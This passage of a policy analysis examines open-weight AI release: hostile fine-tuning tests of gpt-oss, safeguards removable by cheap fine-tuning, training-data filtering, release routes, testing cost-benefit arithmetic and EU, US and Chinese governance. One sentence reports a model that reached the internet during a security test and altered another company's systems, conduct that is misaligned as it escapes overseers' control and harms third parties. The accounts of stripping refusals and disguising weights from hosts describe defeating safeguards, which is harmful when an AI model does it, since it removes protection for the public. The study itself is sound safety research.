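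The cyber result is now out of date. In the tests, no model, including o3, broke into any of the five simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's 32-step attack. gpt-oss failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches, which developers work to correct in every new model. A reassuring test of one model is therefore poor evidence about its successor, as the objection from growing capability would suggest.

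OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains the decision to publish. The company asked whether attackers could raise the model to High in either field, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the hostile versions did not reach High. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests.

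That last comparison used gpt-oss without hostile training. The rival models had none either, so they were treated equally, but the comparison doesn't measure what attackers could make of each model. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities available to attackers without significantly advancing the frontier. They also warn that a series of such releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release makes a large jump.

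### Who sets the standard

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI measured the risk of gpt-oss against "a moving target", used its own internal framework and had no external oversight. OpenAI chose which attacker to consider, which rival models to compare gpt-oss with and how much danger to accept. Because the comparison is with models already on the market, the level of danger OpenAI accepts can rise as those models improve.

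However, o3 was not a lenient choice of comparison. OpenAI could have made gpt-oss look safer by comparing it with ChatGPT Agent, a newer product that it had begun to treat as having High capability in biology in July 2025.

The complaint about oversight is partly right. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered six of the recommendations urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out all but one, which was to state clearly what would make a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the thresholds are set at a safe level, although they can see that the hostile model generally scored below o3.

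METR's role was also limited. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve its published account, and it could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and the review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. As an example, METR describes a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could then download the improved model without the start-up's money or skill.

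Other developers have reported less than OpenAI. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. A reviewer should ask for at least what OpenAI published, and also for the danger threshold, which OpenAI did not publish. The reviewer also needs access to the weights, because outside testers who can only send a model questions can't imitate someone who alters it.

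### Safeguards that survive release

Anyone with modest skill can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and people can also weaken them by accident. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which users damaged a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often failed to detect the damage.

Researchers have therefore looked for more tamper-resistant safeguards, which take more effort to undo once the weights are public. Many try to suppress dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it. Developers often report that their methods withstand further training on thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other teams attack these methods, even the best fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

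A developer can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The researchers first searched the training documents for words associated with dangerous biology. More than 90% of the documents had few or none of these words and were kept. The researchers either removed all the rest or had a small AI model pick out the dangerous ones. The strictest filter removed about 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

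The filtered models had much less knowledge of dangerous biology than a model trained on unfiltered data, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this fine-tuning, which was more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

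The attack took little computing, about 17 hours on two specialised chips. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training text may be the greater obstacle. The dataset they used, along with related data and tests, cost its makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. That would stop many amateurs, but it would matter less to the attacker in the gpt-oss study, who could spend over a million dollars on computing alone.

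Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies in a document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the document could also read it, so the model may add little. But a model that had already learned the subject might search better and make more use of what it found, as a human expert would. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. O'Brien and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a safeguard after training, but none of their models resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

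The experiment's models were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and nobody knows whether a model that large would need a stricter filter or could work out missing facts from harmless text. A developer may not discover that the filter was too weak until the end of training, and might then have to train the model again. Developers therefore have to plan a filtered release months before they can test the finished model.

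OpenAI's experience shows that a weak filter may achieve little. The company cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had no such cut. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half of the relevant papers can still learn most of what they have in common. Casper and colleagues suspect that a filter's success depends on such details, and complain that developers publish too few of them for anyone to compare filters properly.

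### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering training data works best when the dangerous knowledge is precise, appears in a small share of documents and matters to few ordinary users. Much dangerous biology fits this description. A virologist will notice that a model wasn't trained on certain papers about viruses, but a law firm or a translator won't.

Filtering is poorly suited to hacking, because writing safe software requires knowing how software fails, and defenders study the same flaws as attackers. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. The gpt-oss tests suggest a further difficulty. If a model fails at hacking mainly because it can't keep a long task on course, it will improve through general skills that no developer would want to remove. Developers therefore have to rely more on when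 and how they release the model, as they do for harmful advice.

### Five ways to release a model

| Route | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release of the weights | Even a hostile version adds little to what attackers have | The developer can't correct a mistake |
| Staged release, with a hosted service or selected users first | Early use is likely to reveal problems | Attackers can wait for the weights |
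| Delayed release | Defenders need time to prepare | The delay achieves nothing if they don't use it |
| Release of a filtered version | The danger depends on specific knowledge | The developer must plan it before training |
| No release of the weights | A hostile version would be seriously dangerous | Users lose private and independent use |

Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3, then let other users reach the model through its servers before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a useful addition to such a hosted stage. The developer can let customers fine-tune the model with few restrictions, to see what kinds of misuse are likely once the weights are public.

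A developer can also keep part of a model on a server while the rest runs on the user's machine, or make the model run only on approved hardware. Encryption could in principle let users hold a model that they can't run without the developer's help, but present methods handle only tens of millions of parameters, far too few for a frontier model. Users who depend on the developer's server also lose much of the independence they wanted from open weights.

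Some release routes work well together. A developer could publish a filtered model for everyone and, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, offer a hosted version that lets trusted users consult a database of sensitive knowledge. A hospital could then run its own copy of the filtered model, and a vetted virologist could get specialised help from the hosted version.

One developer's caution has a limited effect. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company may publish a model with minimal testing even if another would have considered it too dangerous to release. It proposes shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models.

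### Matching the scrutiny to the frontier

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, offers one set of standards. It scales scrutiny to how a model compares with the best closed ones:

- A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release.
- A model that matches them needs standard tests and shared safety guidance.
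- A model well below them needs only simplified tests, with the developer community and industry largely governing themselves.

The developer then places the model in a zone according to the remaining risk. In the green zone, even versions altered for harmful purposes are broadly acceptable, so the developer can publish the weights. A model in the yellow zone needs staged or restricted access. A model in the red zone crosses a limit, such as a specified level of biological danger, and the developer must suspend its release. Under the framework, the zone can depend partly on society's defences, so a model could become acceptable once DNA suppliers improve their screening.

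This system puts effort where a mistake would add most to existing danger, and it spares the makers of small models an expensive audit. But because the baseline moves, a model can gain dangerous abilities and still be far behind the frontier. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was well below the closed frontier in cyber security, yet it completed an attack that no model had finished before April. Judged only by its distance from the frontier, it would have qualified for light scrutiny in that field. Z.ai also benefits from lighter requirements for trailing models, since its own have usually trailed the best closed ones.

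The framework partly corrects for this by using fixed red lines and advising developers to review how much risk successive releases have added. A reviewer can use the distance from the frontier to decide how much testing to require, but not whether the result is acceptable. As with the stages, the reviewer should measure that distance separately for each danger.

### Working out whether a test is worth the delay

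Testing delays the benefits of a model as well as its harms. Suppose that a developer could spend three more months testing an open-weight model, at a cost to users of $300 million in delayed benefits. The test would catch half of all dangerous flaws, and the developer would fix those it caught. A flaw that it missed would do $10 billion of damage. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

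If *p* is the chance that the model has such a flaw, the expected costs are:

release now = *p* × $10 billion

test first = $300 million + ½ × *p* × $10 billion

Testing saves half of the expected damage, or *p* × $5 billion. That exceeds $300 million when *p* is above 6%.

| Chance of a dangerous flaw | Expected cost of releasing now | Expected cost of testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200 million | $400 million |
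| 6% | $600 million | $600 million |
| 10% | $1 billion | $800 million |

Whether testing is worthwhile depends heavily on what share of flaws the test catches and how much damage a missed flaw could do. If the test caught only a fifth of flaws, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a dangerous flaw were above 15%. If a missed flaw would do $100 billion of damage, that threshold would be 0.6%. More capable models are also more valuable, so delaying them costs more. If the benefits and the possible damage both doubled, the threshold would stay at 6%. But a more capable model is probably also more likely to have a dangerous flaw, so testing would be worthwhile more often.

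A clean result doesn't prove that the model is safe. If the chance of a flaw was 10% before this test, a clean result lowers it only to about 5.3%. That is just below the threshold, so a second test of the same quality and cost would not be worthwhile. If the chance was 20%, it would still be 11% after a clean result, and the developer should test again, provided the new test could find flaws the first one missed.

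The developer may weigh the test differently, because other people suffer most of the damage. If the delay would cost the company $100 million in income and it would have to pay for only $500 million of the damage, it would gain from testing only if the chance of a flaw exceeded 40%. For any chance between 6% and 40%, the test would benefit society but lose the company money, which is a reason not to leave the decision to the developer alone.

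### How irreversibility changes the answer

Suppose the developer offered the same model only through its own servers. If it could find the flaw within weeks and withdraw the model, the damage might be $1 billion instead of $10 billion. The same three-month test would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw exceeded 60%. A closed developer can therefore reasonably leave some problems to be found after launch, but an open-weight developer has to look for them beforehand because it can't withdraw weights that others have downloaded.

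If the developer can't fix a flaw it finds, it would have to withhold the model, and users would lose the rest of its benefits, say $2.1 billion. Catching the flaw would then save $7.9 billion instead of $10 billion, which raises the threshold from 6% to about 7.6%.

The fact that an open release can't be undone is a reason to delay it only if a test result could change the developer's decision or defenders would use the time to prepare. Otherwise, the delay costs $300 million and has no benefit.

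A staged release can reduce the cost of waiting. If most users were content with a hosted service for three months, the delay might cost only $100 million. Careful attackers would wait for the weights, so early use might reveal only a fifth of the flaws. The staged release would still be worthwhile above 5%, a slightly lower threshold than the full test's, if it did no harm of its own. But for a hospital that can't send its records to a server, a staged release is the same as a delay.

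Testing can still be worthwhile when a rival may publish a similar model anyway. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival will immediately publish a model with the same benefits and the same flaw. The test then prevents half as much expected damage, because attackers may already have the rival's model. The expected benefits lost to the delay also fall by half, because users may have that model too, so the threshold remains 6%.

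### Whether attackers abandon old open models

Eiras and colleagues argue that attackers will lose interest in old open models. If they are right, the irreversibility of a release would be less serious, because the damage from a bad release would fade by itself.

Suppose the $10 billion of damage in the example is $2 billion a year for five years. If attackers moved on after the first year, the total would be only $2 billion, and the three-month test would be worthwhile only above 30%. A developer who wrongly accepted the argument would skip many tests it should run.

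The argument holds only if an attacker gets more from the new closed model than from the old open one, even after allowing for refusals, filters and the risk of detection. Someone with a reliable jailbreak might. But *CyberDualEval*'s results count against the argument, and so does the continued use of old open models to make abuse images. An offender whose old model already produces what they want gains little from a stronger one whose provider keeps records.

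When a stronger open model comes out, attackers have more reason to switch to it from an older one. The older model then does less damage, but open release as a whole does not, because the attackers now have a better tool that nobody monitors. A developer assessing a single model might therefore reasonably expect the damage it does to shrink over time, but Eiras and colleagues can't use this to defend open release in general.

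An old model can also become less dangerous as defences improve, though this is likely to take longer in biology than in cyber security.

Researchers could test the argument by tracking the misuse of one open-weight model before and after a much better closed model appears. Downloads of versions modified to remove refusals would be a rough measure of misuse. If these fell much faster than downloads of the ordinary version, the argument would gain some support. Until someone finds such a pattern, a developer should assume that attackers will use the weights for as long as the model can help them.

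## Checking whether governance keeps pace

Attackers can keep using published weights as long as the weights help them, so many people accept open release only if governance keeps pace with what the models can do. Eiras and colleagues ask little of governments. They want laws against misuse, no liability for developers whose models others misuse, and voluntary good practice. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly defences and enforceable rules arrive compared with the models.

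### The pace test

To turn the condition into a test, an assessor takes one dangerous capability and one measure against it, and compares two periods. The capability lag runs from the day a closed model first shows the capability to the day an open-weight model matches it. The time needed runs from the day work on the measure starts to the day it takes effect. If the work started before the closed model appeared, the measure also has a head start. The result is a margin:

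margin = capability lag + head start − time needed

A positive margin means the measure was ready when the weights came out. If the margin is negative, its size is how long anyone could download the capability while the measure was missing.

If nobody starts work on a rule until a closed model has shown the danger, UK AISI's estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability would leave four to seven months to draft, adopt and enforce it. Most legislatures work more slowly than that. Lawmakers can still pass the test by acting in advance, because a law that covers every model above some level of capability needs no new vote when such a model appears.

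A good margin doesn't help if the measure has no effect on open-weight models. Account checks and output filters run on the developer's servers, so they don't affect copies that people run elsewhere. Tests before release work for open-weight models if someone can block a model that fails. Software patches and checks on DNA orders protect people whichever model an attacker uses. Laws against misuse also apply to everyone, but enforcing them depends on the police finding the offender.

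### Five measures against network attacks

UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network gives one measure of the lag between a model first showing a capability and the release of an open-weight model that has it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack, on 7 April 2026. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which had completed it in one of ten runs, 111 days later, on 27 July.

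| Measure | Took effect | Margin | Does it affect open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to Mythos Preview for selected defenders | 7 April 2026 | 111 days early | Yes, where users install the patches that result |
| Enforcement of EU duties for the riskiest models | 2 August 2026 | 6 days late | Yes |
| Voluntary federal tests in the US | 4 August 2026 at the earliest | 8 days late | No |
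| US limits on renting advanced chips abroad | 16 November 2026 | 112 days late | Only future models, by making them harder to train |
| FRONTIER Act, a US bill on advanced AI | Not law by 1 December 2026 | At least 127 days late | Depends on the final text |

The EU figure shows how the formula works. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, 614 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the EU started enforcing these duties 731 days after the Act came into force. The margin is therefore 111 + 614 − 731, or −6 days, so enforcement started slightly too late despite the law's 20-month head start.

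The result is sensitive to the lag. If an open-weight model had taken seven months to match Mythos Preview, EU enforcement and the American tests would both have started in time, and the chip rule would have been nine days late. The FRONTIER Act would have failed either way.

A week's delay did little harm by itself, since Kimi K3 succeeded only once and the simulated network had weak defences. It is more worrying that none of the four government measures could have stopped the release. Only the defenders' head start helped, and many small software makers and users who update slowly did not benefit from it.

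The dates are less certain in biology because nobody has measured how long open-weight models take to catch up there. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged to have reached its CB-1 threshold, was in use by mid-June 2026. If the lag in biology is similar to the general lag of four to six months, an open-weight model could match Mythos 5 between October and December 2026. The new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA were in place by November, which may have been in time. They will protect people only to the extent that suppliers follow them.

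### European rules

The EU has the most developed law on open-weight models. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. They don't have to publish the training data itself, so the Act's "open source" is much closer to what is usually called open-weight.

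Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model does not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption if its licence restricts companies with more than a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3 licence has such a restriction, set at 700 million monthly users.

Models with "systemic risk" lose the exemption. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities or reach. Whether the model is open or closed, Article 55 requires its provider to test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

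A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters a model uses per token, times the number of training tokens. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so a model of its design would cross the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens. But a computation threshold becomes a worse guide to danger as training becomes more efficient. If Moonshot has made training 2.5 times as efficient, as it claims, a developer could now stay under the threshold with a model that would previously have exceeded it. The Commission's power to designate models by capability can make up for this only if officials use it quickly.

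The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Withdrawing an open-weight model ends only the provider's own distribution, so the EU's rules affect these models mainly before release.

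The rules also leave a gap after release. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, but removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) had already found significant gaps in the Act and its draft Code of Practice. *Beyond the Binary* also concludes that existing governance is not equipped for models that nobody can withdraw after release.

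Of the five measures in the table, the EU law nevertheless comes closest to passing the test for a future release. It is in force, it covers open weights, and its duties apply before anyone can download the model. Whether it works will depend on how thoroughly the Commission checks providers' tests.

### American rules

The United States started with a wait-and-see policy. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government not immediately restrict the weights of the largest models. Instead, the government should build up its ability to monitor the risks, including by compelling audits and disclosures if appropriate. The NTIA said effective monitoring would require technical, social, legal and economic expertise, new testing methods and international cooperation.

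This advice passes the pace test only if monitors can find a danger and officials can act on it before the weights are public. Monitoring has improved. CAISI and UK AISI reported on Kimi K3 four days before its weights came out, but neither institute has the power to stop a release.

The federal framework for testing AI models before release doesn't cover open-weight models. President Trump ordered it on 3 June 2026, and officials previewed it to companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and it doesn't restrict open models after their release. Developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before launch, but officials have not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", as Fortune (2026) reports. The White House did not plan to publish the framework,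 so outsiders can't check how officials apply it. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials were considering extending it to open-weight models.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) illustrates the exclusion's odd effect with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. The framework would therefore cover 1.1, which Meta could withdraw, but not 1.2, which Meta couldn't withdraw once its weights were public.

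Officials have shown they can act quickly against a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The same order would have achieved very little against a model that people had already downloaded.

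Congress has been slower. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require companies that train the most capable models to write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill's co-author Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that at the start of December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was still rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. The delay would do further harm if it blocks stricter state rules in the meantime, although Trahan's new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

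Representative Gabe Evans introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), and a House subcommittee approved it five days later. The bill would have the Commerce Department promote American open models and publish assessments of open models from "foreign adversary" countries. The assessments would cover the models' safeguards against misuse and any help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to a press release from Evans's office, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026).

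Public assessments would help anyone estimating marginal risk. But they should also cover American models, because someone planning a biological attack could use a model from any country. The press release also doesn't mention any power to delay a dangerous release, so the bill would improve the government's knowledge of open-weight models without giving it a way to act in time.

### Chinese models and the length of the lag

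Much of the American debate in 2026 concerned where open-weight models come from, not whether their weights are public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions in the same week that a White House official accused Moonshot of distillation, and Beijing threatened reprisals (Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*). Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by mid-October the US had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist, and describes a mix of technical defences, limits on government purchasing and support for American competitors instead.

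Some worries about Chinese models should not count toward the marginal risk of open release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists propaganda, hidden instructions and insecure code, all of which threaten the people who use the models. It reports that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned a topic sensitive to Beijing. It also cites a 2025 CAISI test that is relevant to misuse, in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. But anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so this gap matters most for people who use the models through a hosting company.

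A government can improve its margin on the pace test by preparing faster or by lengthening the capability lag. American chip policy might lengthen the lag by withholding the chips that Chinese developers train on. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a rule of 16 November that requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) adds that the rule requires companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get licences for advanced chips, but exempts systems used by online retailers and social media firms.

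Policy has not moved steadily in this direction, however. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. By May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, although Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then. Nvidia later said it had stopped shipments. Nobody has measured how much any of these changes lengthened the lag. They can't affect weights that are already public, and they don't address American open-weight models.

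### China and Britain

China's leaders publicly support open release. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Wire China reports that he also warned about the advance of AI in the same speech, and suggests that Beijing may now need to set limits.

The support also has a geopolitical side. In *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, the state-run newspaper Global Times says Evans's bill applies a double standard because it promotes American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the foreign models are safe.

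So far, there are clearer signs of actual limits at companies than in law. Z.ai voluntarily delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, and the red lines in the framework it helped write are also voluntary. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI regulate services offered to the public in mainland China, so they have little direct effect on someone who downloads a Chinese model elsewhere.

*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the UK security think tank RUSI, finds that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, but urges the government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals routinely use them. These powers let the authorities obtain communications and other data. The police can ask a closed model's provider for records of a fraudster's use, but if he runs an open-weight model himself, no model provider has any,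 so investigators may have to look for evidence on his computer or at the company that rented him the hardware.

Eiras and colleagues' advice depends most on this part of governance. A government that relies on punishing misuse needs to identify the people responsible, and open weights make that harder. Clearer powers would help only if the police also had the staff and technical skill to use them. RUSI is right to want this settled early, because in the EU most of the delay over abuse imagery came before lawmakers agreed to act.

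### The dispute of July 2026

The argument over Kimi K3 made the industry's disagreements about regulation public. On 24 July Microsoft and 24 other companies and organisations published a letter against restrictions on open weights. More than 50 companies had backed it by 28 July, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026). A copy that Microsoft published in August lists about 270 names, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

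The signatories want the government to widen access to computing, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They oppose a prohibition but not all regulation, and they call for rigorous evaluation and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms".

When regulators could act depends on what counts as demonstrated. If a test showing that a model can do something dangerous is enough, they could act before release, and governance could follow the letter and still pass the pace test. If someone has to be harmed first, they would act only after the weights were public. That delay may be acceptable for fraud, where defenders can learn from each case, but not for an attack that could kill many people.

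Anthropic was the only frontier AI company that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejected their claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

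Anthropic proposes three measures instead of a ban: stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale copying of American models' outputs, and mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, and less capable models from start-ups and universities could be exempt. Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

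Critics doubt that this differs much from a ban. The post *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026) argues that Anthropic's proposals amount to one. Whether they do depends on how a regulator would set the test. Suppose a closed model with good filters and an open-weight model are equally capable of giving dangerous help. If the test includes filters but assumes that attackers will remove them from the open-weight model, the closed model may pass while the open one fails. This would in effect forbid publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, but still allow the release of less capable ones, which are most of the models people download.

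Amodei says testing must be global to be effective, which poses a harder problem for Anthropic because it would require China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. Until China agrees, mandatory US tests would bind American developers of open models but might not cover the leading open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly warns that restrictions could favour large firms without stopping capable attackers. It wants regulators to focus on capability, risk and controls they can enforce.

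Both sides have money at stake. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks accuses Anthropic in particular of regulatory capture, saying it seeks rules that only it could easily comply with. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so cheaper open ones threaten its business. Amodei replies that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal.

The same suspicion applies to the signatories. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers for them, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing them. Rules that slowed the release of open models could cost all four money. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion of open weights from the federal tests partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and a new association of small technology companies.

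Commercial interest doesn't predict every position, though. On 22 July Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing a position against open models. Within days OpenAI and Google, which both depend on selling access to closed models, had signed the letter. Because both sides have commercial motives, an assessor should look for independent evidence, above all tests by people who sell neither models nor chips. Those motives don't show that either side is wrong about the risk.

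### Whether national rules can reach foreign models

The most practical objection to regulating open weights is that a country can control only its own developers. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers.

MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He wants to ban any model that fails its safety assessment, whatever its origin. The ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would seldom look for them. He compares it to gun control, which improves public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

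The comparison with guns overstates what a ban could do. Unlike a criminal who sells a gun, someone who shares a file keeps the original, and one leaked copy can supply everyone, as with the custom models for making child abuse images.

The reply is more convincing for the largest models because they need so much hardware. Few people own enough chips to run Kimi K3, so most who downloaded the weights would need a cloud provider. If providers had to refuse to run a banned model, many potential attackers would lose access until a smaller model matched it, perhaps up to a year later. A rule for hosts and cloud providers could give defenders several more months, which is longer than most of the lags measured for cyber security.

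But cloud providers would have to recognise the model. Someone who rents chips can rename the files, alter the weights slightly or encrypt them, and the provider can't inspect every customer's work without reading confidential data. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on rented hardware to keep its records private would have good reason to object to that inspection. Foreign providers are beyond the direct reach of American law, and MacCarthy regards this as the real gap in enforcement.

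The weeks around a release may offer a better opportunity. The government institutes had enough time to test Kimi K3 in the eleven days between its announcement and the release of its weights, though a 30-day review starting at the announcement would have ended 19 days after the release. A government could require the main hosting sites to wait for a result before offering a very capable model. Copies might still appear elsewhere, but a developer that wanted the attention and customers a normal release brings would have a reason to submit its model earlier.

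Foreign developers want those customers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of giving the weights away and selling products and services around them. MacCarthy would use access to the American market as leverage, requiring every model, open or closed, foreign or American, to meet US safety rules before entering. He thinks this would also strengthen America's position in safety talks with China, since exempting open models gives away something China wants.

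The objection therefore holds for copies that determined attackers already have, but not for most other users. National rules can slow the spread of a dangerous foreign model and give its developer a reason to test it. They can't undo the release, so they matter most where a few months' delay helps defenders a lot, which is true of patching software but not of preparing vaccines.

### Open release without voluntary practice

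Eiras and colleagues want good practices, such as documenting data, testing models openly and auditing security, to remain voluntary. They also advise against holding developers liable for misuse, with good reason. A developer can't foresee every use of a model or supervise strangers who run it, and the threat of lawsuits would frighten a university laboratory more than a company with a large legal department.

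Their case for open release also relies on this voluntary practice to contain most of the risk that remains. The record so far is poor. Developers rarely test how their models hold up against hostile fine-tuning before release, and the image tools on Hugging Face go unchecked.

Partial compliance helps less than it might seem to, because an attacker can choose among models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefits of open release are worth 100, and that the harm would be 150 without precautions and 60 with them. If nine developers out of ten take precautions, the harm could still be close to 150, because attackers will prefer the tenth developer's model if it is about as capable as the others. Averaging across the ten developers would put the harm at 69, well below the benefits, but that assumes attackers use all ten models equally.

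The conclusion can still hold for some models. If the harm without precautions were only 40, the benefits would outweigh it even if no developer took any. This is probably the case for most small models, and for open models used to write fraudulent emails, because they add little to what criminals already have. The advice to punish misuse and leave developers alone still looks reasonable for these models. The conclusion is much weaker for image and video models that can produce realistic depictions of sexual abuse, and for the most capable models in cyber security and biology, where the claim that marginal risk is small needs fresh evidence.

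Liability could supply some of the missing incentive. A developer that pays for only a small part of the damage may skip tests that society would want it to run. But if it had to pay for every misuse of its model, it might never publish one. A government could instead make developers liable only if they published a highly capable model without adequate tests, or despite a test result showing it was dangerous. A developer that had tested honestly would be no more liable than it is now for crimes other people commit with its model.

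Such a rule would depart from the voluntary approach of Eiras and colleagues for only a few models. It would also need to be in place before the first serious attack. Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones, so a government that waits for that attack before requiring tests will be regulating the models that come after the one the attacker used.

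## Judging the open release of far more capable systems

Tests before release are useful only if testers can recognise a dangerous system in time. Nobody knows whether they could do so for long-term systems, which would perform well on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Eiras and colleagues still favour releasing such systems openly, and call open models "key to avoiding existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. Present models provide only indirect evidence about this claim, so an assessor has to judge it mainly by whether each step of the argument holds.

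### Before and after technical alignment

The argument depends on technical alignment, which Eiras and colleagues define as making an AI system behave in line with the intentions, values and safety requirements of its "creators and providers".

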